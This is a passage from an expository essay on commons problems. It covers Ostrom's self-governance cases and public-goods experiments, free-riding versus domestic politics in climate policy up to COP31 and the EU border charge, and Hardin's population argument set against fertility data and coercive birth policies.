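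The review also describes cases that fit the list badly. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, so a sharp boundary would get in their way. Other studies found that contact with outside markets weakened local cooperation. People who can earn a living elsewhere have less to lose if the resource fails.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

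Real villages differ in too many ways to show what each rule does by itself, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested talk and penalties separately and together in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Eight players each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return fell as the group put more into it. This is the herder model with different numbers. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared investment, but self-interested players would put in 64. That leaves about 40% of the best possible surplus, by the formula 4n/(n + 1)².

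Players who had plenty of tokens and could not talk did even worse, keeping about a fifth of the surplus. When groups could talk face to face before each round, they kept nearly three-quarters, even though their promises were not binding. This is hard to explain if everyone cares only about their own earnings. It makes more sense if many players wanted to cooperate as long as the others did, because their problem would then have been closer to a stag hunt.

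When players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine someone else, they did so often enough that the fees and fines cancelled out the gains from greater restraint. But groups that talked once and then chose to adopt penalties kept about 90% of the surplus, even after paying for the penalties. Selection may explain part of this, since groups that agree on penalties may be more cooperative to begin with.

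The players in these groups stayed together, so a player who fined someone could gain later if the fine improved that person's behaviour. Fehr and Gächter (1999) removed that motive in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper they published the following year. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and could put any number into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, they earned 32 each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. If one player contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free-rider earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

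In half of the rounds, players could then see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce that person's earnings. The first penalty point cost one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. If all three contributors each spent one token on the free-rider, the free-rider's earnings fell from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than he or she would have earned by contributing. In some sessions the researchers drew new groups at random from 24 people every round, so a punisher was unlikely to meet the same person again. If all players were selfish, none would pay to punish under these conditions, and the option would make no difference.

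Punishment made a large difference to contributions. Without it, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing in the final round. With it, players contributed on average between 50% and 95% of what they had, and in groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last of the ten rounds, even though they knew it was the last. *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2001) repeated the experiment and also found a sharp rise in contributions. However, higher contributions do not always leave people richer, because each punishment costs both the punisher and the punished player money.

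People can also punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. Students in every city punished free-riders, but in some cities they were just as harsh on players who had given as much as the punisher or more. Boston and Melbourne had the least of this antisocial punishment, and Muscat and Athens had the most.

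Players seem to have punished high contributors partly out of revenge. Nobody learned who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious people to suspect, and players who lost money to punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next. Average contributions ranged from 29% in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most, and were lower where people punished cooperators more. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishing cooperators was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

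Unlike players in the game, a farmer in Valencia has to make an accusation openly, and elected officials decide the case under a rule that everyone knows. The experiments show that many people will pay to punish a free-rider, which helps explain how users enforce their own rules, but not that it is wise to let everyone punish anyone they like.

### Who gets left out

Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted while others had failed, so they prove that self-government can work but give little evidence of how often it does. She acknowledged this and also studied failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka where the users never solved their problems.

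The successful groups also had advantages that many others lack. Families stayed for generations and expected their children to inherit the land. Members did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. These conditions make repeated cooperation easier even without clever rules. Some of the critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss think that groups succeed mostly because of trust and mutual dependence, and that the principles are largely a result of these. If so, strangers who copied Valencia's rules might not follow them as reliably as people in Valencia did.

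Managing a commons successfully for its members could cause hardship for others. Törbel's articles of 1483 gave outsiders who bought land in the village no right to the common pasture. The villagers also kept their numbers down through late marriage, celibacy and emigration. The pasture survived partly because some people who might have lived from it had to go elsewhere.

Even insiders did not always have a say. In Alicante, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigators' assembly, but 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. Ostrom counts Alicante as a success, though this requirement fits poorly with the principle that most users should be able to help change the rules.

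### Governing at several levels

For problems too large for one village to manage, such as the care of a whole river, Ostrom's answer was "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies of different sizes each have some authority of their own. Small groups use what they know about local conditions and about one another. Larger bodies settle disputes between the groups and deal with harm that crosses their borders.

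Having many users is much less of an obstacle when they can divide a resource into parts that small groups can watch. Irrigators in Murcia, south of Valencia, organised themselves in this way. The area has 13,300 farms, too many for all the farmers to know one another, but they belong to about 30 canal communities, each with its own guards. The heads of all the canals meet every year to approve a common budget. A monthly lottery picks five of them, along with two inspectors, to sit on a court that hears disputes.

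A modern example is the groundwater of Los Angeles, which Ostrom began studying in the early 1960s. Cities, companies and landowners were pumping water from underground basins faster than rain replaced it, and seawater threatened to ruin the wells near the coast. Replacing the natural storage in just one basin with water towers would have cost about $3 billion. The pumpers formed associations, went to court, negotiated limits on how much each could take, and set up public districts to manage the basins. In the 1980s, William Blomquist, one of Ostrom's doctoral students, found that the arrangements still worked and the basins were in much better condition.

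The pumpers had a lot of help, though. State courts could make their settlements binding, and those who cut back could buy water from northern California or the Colorado River at a higher price. The case supports combining local bargaining with higher authority, but it doesn't show that the pumpers could have managed alone.

The general evidence for this idea is weaker than the evidence for the more local principles. The 2010 review by Cox and colleagues found that organisation at several levels had the weakest link with success, and it did not test whether any of the principles work for systems too large for a community to run. Murcia and Los Angeles each lie within a single state that can enforce agreements. Ostrom later applied the idea to climate change, where no court can enforce agreements on all the countries involved.

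## Climate: is free-riding what blocks action?

Governments deciding how far to cut their emissions face a problem like that of the herders on Hardin's pasture. A country that pays for cleaner power gets a small part of the benefit, and other countries get the rest free. Many economists blame this free-riding for the slow progress on climate change. Some political scientists think the main obstacle is conflict within countries, where coal companies, miners and motorists fight policies that would cost them money. The two explanations call for different remedies. Tariffs on countries that do too little are a sensible response to free-riding, but they don't help a government that can't get a fuel tax past its own voters.

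### What a country gains by cutting its own emissions

A country that bears 2% of the world's climate damage suffers 2% of the harm from its own emissions. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. The country loses 50 cents for every tonne it emits, so a government that counts only national costs will only make cuts that cost less than 50 cents a tonne. A cut that costs $10 a tonne would leave the world $15 better off, but the country making it would lose $9.50.

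The economist William Nordhaus, in *Climate Clubs* (2015), states this as a general rule. If a tonne does worldwide damage γ and country i bears a share θ_i of it, the carbon price that suits the country best is

τ_i = θ_i γ.

If the world had ten equal countries and each acted in its own interest, each would choose a carbon price a tenth of the ideal. Real countries differ in size, and the large ones have more reason to act. Nordhaus assumes that each country's share of the damage matches its share of world output, and finds that the average price would be about 12% of the ideal. The incentive to act is weaker still because today's taxpayers would pay for the cuts, while most of the benefit would go to people born later.

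In Nordhaus's model, a tonne of emissions does the same damage however much other countries emit, so a country's best carbon price doesn't depend on what the others do. The herder model is different because when one herder holds back, the grass improves and the others add animals.

### Why large treaties require little

Countries can refuse to join a treaty, and most treaties let them leave. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that a climate treaty must therefore be "self-enforcing", meaning that members gain by staying in. He concluded that such treaties tend to have either many members who each do little or a few who do a lot.

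A small model shows why. Ten identical countries can each cut emissions by x units at a cost of x²/2, and each unit that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gains. If m countries sign a treaty and do what is best for them jointly, each cuts m units. If one then leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and each remaining member cuts m − 1. The table leaves out the benefit from cuts by countries that never joined, which is the same whether the country stays or leaves.

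| Members of the treaty | Net gain to a country that stays | Net gain to a country that leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

No treaty with more than three members is stable. Nordhaus also finds that stable groups have only two or three countries, no matter how many countries exist or how severe the damage is. If the ten countries paired off, they would make a fifth of the ideal effort, compared with a tenth without treaties.

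A broad treaty is more likely to hold if it requires little. Suppose all ten countries agree to cut x units each. A country that drops back to 1 unit while the others keep cutting x gains (x − 1)²/2. The gain from quitting is 40.5 at the ideal level of 10 units but only 0.5 at 2 units, where a little diplomatic embarrassment might be enough to deter it. The 2-unit treaty still leaves each country with a net gain of 18, nearly twice the 9.5 it would get without a treaty.

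The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries but had no effective penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. When Nordhaus ran simulations that started with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time, until each country was doing only what suited it alone. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

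### Tariffs on countries that stay out

Nordhaus's solution is a "climate club". Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested this in a model of 15 countries and regions, using 2011 data.

No region joins if the tariff is zero. If the agreed carbon price is $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff is enough for the club to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, the club needs a tariff of about 5%. At $100, the club achieves very little at most of the tariffs Nordhaus tried, and some regions stay out even at the highest, 10%.

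For the United States, for example, the tariff turns joining from a loss into a gain. With a $25 carbon price and no tariff, it would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. If the other rich countries were members and the tariff were 4%, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining, because it would avoid the tariff and could charge it to non-members.

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises much faster than the price. In the ten-country model, the gain from quitting grows with the square of the extra effort, while a given tariff does the same harm whatever the carbon price. This is a serious limitation because the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, well above the highest price Nordhaus tested. Modest tariffs could support a carbon price that high only if cutting emissions had become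 much cheaper than it was in 2011.

Nordhaus also assumes that non-members do not retaliate. Members in his model are willing to impose the tariff because they profit from it, but a trade war could wipe out that profit. He wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation, and warned that the idea could endanger the trading system. The burden would also be uneven. South Africa, which burns a lot of coal, joined only 45% of the clubs with a tariff in the model, and often lost money whether it joined or not.

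### Games about a shared disaster

Nordhaus's model treats the damage from each tonne as constant, but scientists also worry about thresholds, such as the point at which an ice sheet starts to melt irreversibly. A threshold can make cooperation easier, as with the villagers' bridge, because nobody wants to make the group fall short.

Milinski and colleagues tested this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper that repeats part of their experiment, describes the rules. Six players received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them, with each player giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they reached the target, their contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and they kept the rest of their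 money. If they missed it, they risked losing the rest too. The researchers set this risk at 90%, 50% or 10%.

| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Average left to a player who gives nothing in a group that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. When the risk is 10%, players are better off if everyone gives nothing, so the failures in those groups are not evidence of free-riding. When the risk is 90%, every player would be far better off in a successful group, yet half the groups failed. Players had to agree on how to split the cost without talking to each other, and anyone who waited for others to make up the difference put everyone's money at risk.

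Splitting the cost is harder when players differ in wealth, as countries do. In some sessions of the later experiment, players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones tended to give up a larger share of their money.

Cooperation also depends on whether people know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how much harm crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

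Suppose ten countries must cut emissions by 150 units in total to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 40, and each unit costs 1 to cut. If the others have cut 149 units, the last country can spend 1 to avoid losing 40. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Within that range, cutting one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 4 to the ten countries together but only 0.4 to the country that pays for it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

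Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why governments agree on a collective goal and then act as if they could not see the danger. The explanation is plausible, but the players in these games decide for themselves, while a government has to deal with voters and industries that disagree about what to do.

### The view that the main conflict is at home

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that there is little evidence that free-riding blocks climate action. In their view, climate policy depends mostly on "distributive conflict" between people who would gain from it and people who would lose. They argue that governments act when supporters of climate policy are strong enough at home, whatever other countries do and whether or not a treaty exists. The European Union, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005,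 even though President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001.

They also pointed out that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. A government that does nothing may be waiting for others to pay, or it may be protecting its coal industry. In both cases, its leaders have an incentive to blame other countries.

*Comment*, the published reply by Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), concerns what the free-riding theory predicts. Aklin and Mildenberger had taken it to predict that countries match each other's policies, and that they do nothing unless a formal agreement limits free-riding. Nordhaus's formula gives reason to doubt that the theory predicts either. Under the formula, a country's best carbon price is its own share of the damage, whatever others do, so a free-rider has no reason to match anyone. That price is also above zero, so even a free-rider does something without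 a treaty. The European carbon market therefore isn't enough to refute the theory. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) kept to their original position.

Cases where the theories make different predictions are better tests. If free-riding is the main obstacle, a country's effort should depend on its share of the damage and on any penalties it faces from abroad, and a change of government should make little difference. If domestic politics is the main obstacle, effort should change when an election brings a different coalition to power, when the government compensates those who lose from climate policy, or when a clean industry becomes large enough to lobby.

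The United States fits the domestic explanation better. It joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump, while its share of climate damage hardly changed. Sweden also doesn't fit the simplest free-riding model. It produces well under 1% of world output, so even if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage, a purely self-interested Sweden would set a carbon price of less than $2, but it taxes petrol and heating fuel at more than $100 a tonne. It has long taxed factories that compete with foreign ones more lightly, though, which suggests that other countries' policies do matter when trade is involved.

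But free-riding can also affect the conflict at home. A coal miner's losses are local, while most of the benefit of closing the mine goes to foreigners, who can't vote in the miner's country. If a country kept the full benefit of its cuts, it would have more winners to outvote the losers and more money to compensate the losers. So free-riding probably explains part of the gap between what countries do and what would be best for the world, while domestic politics explains more of why similar countries differ and why a country reverses its policy.

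### What people would pay

If fear of free-riders decided public opinion, voters would support climate policy more when other countries promised to act. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Unconditional pledges by other countries raised support, but offers to cut emissions if others did the same did not, even though negotiators usually try to overcome free-riding with such offers.

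Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43% of their compatriots would do so, and the average guess was too low in every country.

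That error could do real harm if people are like the Spanish irrigators, who were willing to obey the rules as long as most others did. In that case, telling people the true figure would be a cheap way to increase cooperation. It would probably achieve less than the survey suggests, because people can say yes to an interviewer without giving anything up. In 2018, a planned rise in fuel tax set off months of protests in France, and the government cancelled the increase.

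### Why the ozone treaty worked

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that were common in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and the world has stopped producing about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

Phasing out the chemicals cost far less relative to the benefits than acting on climate change does. A country gains by acting alone if its own share of the worldwide benefit is greater than the cost. If its share is 2%, the worldwide benefit has to be more than 50 times the cost, but if its share is a quarter, the benefit only has to be more than four times the cost. American officials estimated that the phase-out would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if no other country took part.

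The treaty also banned members from trading in the chemicals with non-members. Once the biggest markets had joined, a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers, so joining became the better choice for the rest, as in a stag hunt. Members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of environmental treaties, which found that very few got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that those few included penalties like the trade ban.

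The ozone treaty does not settle the argument about free-riding, because its domestic politics were also easier than those of climate change. A few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy, and many of the companies and workers who produce them have nothing comparable to switch to.

### How cheap clean power changes the choice

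The commons analysis assumes that cutting emissions costs a country money, which is no longer always true. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Where a solar farm is cheaper than a new coal plant, a country gains by building it even if nobody else does, and it gets cleaner air too. That decision is not a social dilemma, just as paying for a public good is not one when the good is cheap enough.

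Lower costs also change domestic politics. Solar companies, battery makers and owners of electric cars now have an interest in policies that would have had few powerful supporters twenty years ago. Lower costs help under either theory, so it would be sensible to subsidise new technology even before we know which theory is right.

Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid. But meeting most of the growth doesn't replace existing fossil fuel use. An old coal plant can be cheaper to run than to replace, and clean ways of making steel and cement usually still cost more. If some countries burn less oil, its price falls, which encourages others to burn more.

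### Emissions, treaties and border charges in 2026

The same report projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not be falling at all. Part of the decline comes from the conflict in Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive. Emissions from coal are still rising slightly. Total emissions, including those from land-use changes such as deforestation, are up from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the world will use up its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming in less than four years.

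The latest American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), the country is also due to leave the wider UN climate convention in February 2027, and it would have to belong to the convention to rejoin Paris. American emissions are still on course to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because coal use is dropping after an unusual spike the year before. India's are set to rise by 4.4%. One year's figures are not enough to judge how much the withdrawal matters, since governments and companies plan power stations years ahead.

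The United States sent no official delegation to COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes visiting American lawmakers and governors who promised that the country would return, just after Democrats had won the congressional elections. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, expected broader American leadership on climate only under a Democratic president from 2029, so the country's position would again depend on who wins its elections.

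The conference failed to agree on its main text, the "Antalya pact". The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) puts most of the blame on European threats to walk out and says that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. That account comes from an advocacy network critical of the EU. Decisions at these conferences need consensus, so a few countries can block a text that most would accept. Around 80 countries did sign a separate pledge to get 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

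The EU has meanwhile started to charge for the carbon emitted in making some of its imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers will have to buy certificates for these emissions. Sales begin on 1 February 2027 and will cover goods imported during 2026 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 types of product from 2028, mostly goods containing a lot of steel or aluminium. This would raise the annual value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

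The EU charges only for the carbon in particular goods, while the tariff in Nordhaus's club would apply to everything a non-member sells. The EU charge is mainly meant to stop factories from moving to places without a carbon price. Nordhaus considered charges like this and found that they do little to get other countries to cut emissions, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. The United States, for example, exported less than 1% of the electricity it generated.

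The European charge gives other governments one reason to price carbon themselves. The EU deducts any carbon price a producer has already paid abroad, so a country that introduces one can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the EU has explicitly recognised Turkey's new carbon market for this purpose.

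India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed the charge without their agreement. Critics also think it is unfair to developing countries and limits their chances to industrialise, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Nordhaus would have excused the poorest countries from his club until they reached a middle income. The EU's charge has no such exemption, although India and South Africa would be too rich to qualify for one.

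## Population: do private choices about children add up to collective ruin?

Climate negotiators argue about how much each country emits and mostly ignore population. Hardin thought population was the real problem, and he wrote his 1968 essay to argue that it would not correct itself. He reasoned that parents enjoy their own children, while everyone shares the burden of making room for them. If that reasoning is right, there will be far too many people if couples choose the size of their own families. But birth rates have since fallen so far that some economists now worry about having too few people.

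### The argument for limiting births

Lloyd compared the labour market to a common pasture. A couple's children will look for work alongside everyone else's, and each extra worker lowers wages a little for all of them. If a couple marry late and have two children instead of six, those two still enter a crowded market, so the couple gain very little from their prudence.

Hardin blamed the welfare state as well. If each family had only its own resources, he wrote, and the children of careless parents starved, the public would have no reason to interfere. But modern societies don't let children starve, so parents can pass part of the cost of raising them to others. In 1967, about 30 governments agreed that decisions about family size belong to the family alone. Hardin thought people had to reject this right openly, or the "freedom to breed" would ruin everyone.

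### The lifeboat

*Living on a lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974) applied the same reasoning to relations between rich and poor countries. Hardin imagined 50 people in a lifeboat with room for 60, and another 100 in the water asking to come aboard. If the passengers take everyone, the boat sinks. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to choose which ten. Hardin recommended taking nobody. He granted that this was unjust, and told passengers who felt guilty to give up their own seats.

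Hardin's main target was a proposed world food bank, which countries would pay into according to their means and draw on according to their needs. He expected the same countries to pay every time and the same countries to draw, so governments in poor countries would have no reason to store grain for bad years. He also thought the food would make later famines worse, because a population that had outgrown its food supply would keep growing instead of shrinking in the next famine, and the emergency after that would be bigger. He compared this to a ratchet and expected it to end in total collapse.

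Mandle (2004), in *Lifeboat Ethics*, complained that Hardin dismisses blame as irrelevant, then almost immediately accuses "slovenly rulers" of failing to save. Hardin could reply that incentives matter whether or not anyone is to blame. A more serious problem is that the rulers who fail to store grain are rarely the people who starve, so refusing to send food puts little pressure on the rulers. Hardin's ratchet also works only if people who survive a famine keep having as many children as before.

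Hardin treated immigration as another commons, and his views on it have strongly influenced how people read the rest of his work. He said that his argument concerned only numbers and assumed that immigrants and natives were of equal "quality". But he also suggested that a country that rationed births might give refugees fewer birth rights than natives. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups in the United States, lists him as a white nationalist. Hostility to his politics began early. Science for the People's *Hardin's Lifeboat Adrift* called even the 1968 essay "a thinly disguised attack on community owned property". His politics are a good reason to check his examples carefully, but fifty years of birth data are a better test of whether free choice about children leads to ruin.

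### What happened to birth rates

World population growth had already peaked in the 1960s when Hardin wrote in 1974 that it was more than 2% a year and showed no sign of slowing. It is now below 1%. He also warned that India's population might grow from 600 million to 1,200 million by 2001. The census that year counted about 1,030 million, and India passed 1,200 million roughly a decade later, so his figure was not far off. But he was badly wrong about food. He doubted that new crop varieties could raise production much, and India's wheat harvest then grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to more than 110 million in 2023.

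Bangladesh is a good test of the ratchet. At independence in 1971, women there had nearly seven children each on average. The country depended heavily on food aid for years afterwards, and health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes. The average has since fallen to a little over two children.

World fertility has followed a similar path, falling from about five children per woman in 1950 to slightly more than two now, according to Geruso and Spears (2026) in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. Two in three people live in countries with fertility below replacement, the level that keeps a population stable without migration. Economics Observatory's *Baby Bust* (2026) gives a world figure of about 2.25 for 2023. Replacement is about 2.1 in rich countries but somewhat higher for the world, because more girls die before they can have children. World fertility may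 therefore already be below replacement.

If the wish for a large family passes from parents to children, as Hardin's argument against conscience assumed, people who have it should eventually outnumber everybody else. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that this is not enough to keep a population growing. Suppose each couple in a group has three children, but only 60% of the children grow up to want large families too. Each couple then leaves 1.8 successors, fewer than the two needed to replace them, so the group shrinks. The mechanism has not stopped fertility from falling so far, but it might still matter in the distant future, because a group like the Amish, who have many more children and keep most of them in the community, can grow for a long time.

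Forecasters disagree about when the population will peak. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) forecasts a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

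Part of the gap comes from the UN's assumption, noted in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, that fertility will gradually rise to 1.4 children per woman in countries whose populations have already peaked. Geruso and Spears found no such recovery once lifetime births per woman had fallen low. The UN's date therefore looks rather late, although long-range forecasts are unreliable, and those made in 1968 were wrong about the present.

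### Why people have fewer children

Countries with more education, higher incomes and fewer child deaths tend to have lower fertility, which suggests that development is the cause. But the link is much weaker within countries over time. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, whose abstract appears in Taylor (2026), *Winter 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, found that over the past 60 years, countries that made the most progress in education, income or child survival did not have much larger falls in fertility than the rest. They think marriage and inheritance customs, along with the spread of new norms, help to explain the difference.

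Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), reports that fertility has fallen mainly in poor and middle-income countries, and mainly among women with less money and schooling. They conclude that none of the usual explanations fits. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

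Hardin mocked the idea that rising incomes would lower birth rates by themselves. He was partly right, since income alone explains less of the decline than many people assumed. But he concluded that only famine or coercion could lower birth rates, and in most countries neither was necessary.

### Coercion in China and India

China's fertility fell from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to less than three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began. During the 1970s officials had pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and stop at two or three children, often with considerable compulsion. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) estimates the effect of each policy by comparing China's actual fertility with that of a hypothetical China without the policies, constructed from other countries' data. By this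 estimate, the 1970s campaign reduced fertility substantially, but the one-child policy added little.

The one-child policy did enormous harm. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them on people who had no real choice. Many parents wanted their only child to be a son, and some aborted, abandoned or neglected daughters. By the mid-2000s there were about 120 boys for every 100 girls at birth, compared with a normal ratio of about 105.

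China allowed all couples a second child from 2016, but births kept falling. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) cites UN figures that put China's fertility at 1.0 children per woman in 2023. Thompson cites surveys in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* in which the share of young Chinese women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. The government now pays for births, which it used to punish. *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) mentions "birth support policies" that China introduced in 2024.

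India's sterilisation drive was shorter. Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in 1975 and gave officials sterilisation quotas to fill. Some officials withheld wages, licences or ration cards from people who refused. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, three times as many as the year before, and an official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Voters removed the government in 1977. The drive discredited family planning for years, and vasectomy never regained its earlier popularity. India's fertility fell from about five children per woman in the mid-1970s to about two today, mostly under programmes that relied far less on force, though these too set targets and paid people to accept sterilisation.

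Coercion can reduce births, and China's campaign in the 1970s probably did. But Thailand and South Korea had similar declines without compulsory limits, and Hardin did not seriously consider that births could fall without coercion.

### Which costs and benefits of a birth fall on others

Even when fertility falls, parents could still be having too many children, or too few. In *Population Policy and Externalities to Childbearing*, Lee and Miller (1990) start from the case where births have no externalities. If couples are well informed and care about their own children's future, their decisions should then add up to a good result for society.

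Not every effect on other people counts as an externality. An essay on the website of MAHB, a network of people worried about overpopulation, complains that other people's children cause traffic jams and make housing expensive. Traffic on a free road is an externality, because nobody gains from the delay. Higher house prices are different, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. Lee and Miller leave out such effects, which pass through markets. Lloyd's argument about wages has the same weakness, because when extra workers reduce other workers' pay, employers save the same amount. That may be a good reason to worry about inequality, but it doesn't mean society as a whole has lost anything.

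Some costs do fall on others without any matching gain. A new person adds to pollution wherever polluting is free, and takes a share of whatever the public owns, such as a country's oil revenue.

A birth can also benefit strangers. Defending a country costs much the same whether it has 50 million people or 60 million, so more taxpayers mean a smaller bill for each. A useful invention can serve everyone at no extra cost, and a larger population will probably produce more inventors.

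Public pensions are a particularly clear case of private choices leading to too few births. Where old people depend on their own children, parents receive much of the return on raising them. Where today's workers pay the pensions of everyone who has retired, a couple with four children and a couple with none can draw the same pension. Each couple then does best if it free-rides on a public good by letting other people raise the next generation of taxpayers. A child's benefit to others is smaller than the child's lifetime contributions, however, because the child will eventually claim a pension too.

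The rules for sharing public wealth can also change the result. Suppose a government limits emissions, sells the permits for $100,000 and divides the money equally among 100 people, who get $1,000 each. If one more person is born, everyone gets about $990. The newcomer's share comes from the other 100 people, and the parents lose only about $10 each. If each family instead permanently owns its share of the permits and passes it on, a couple with more children has to divide the same share among them, and nobody else loses anything. The number of people and the amount of pollution are the same in both cases, but only paying everyone equally gives parents a reason to have more children than is best for the group.

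### What one more child costs other people

*Calculation of a Population Externality* (Bohn and Stuart, 2015) estimates the size of this effect for greenhouse gases. In their model, emissions above a critical level would be catastrophic, so the government caps them and divides the permit revenue equally. Parents care about their own children but ignore how another birth reduces the share going to other people's children. Bohn and Stuart compared the number of births parents would choose with the number that would be best for parents as a group, and calculated the tax on children that would close the gap.

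The tax came to 21.1% of average income per child in the long run. For the United States, that is roughly $10,000 a year for 30 years. The figure ranges from 6.8% to 95.7% depending on how parents weigh the number of their children against how well off those children will be. The 21.1% figure also assumes that without a cap, population would grow as fast as it did between 1990 and 2005. If fertility starts at replacement, which is much closer to the world today, the tax falls to 5.1%. It disappears in the long run if an economy can keep 60% of its output without emitting anything.

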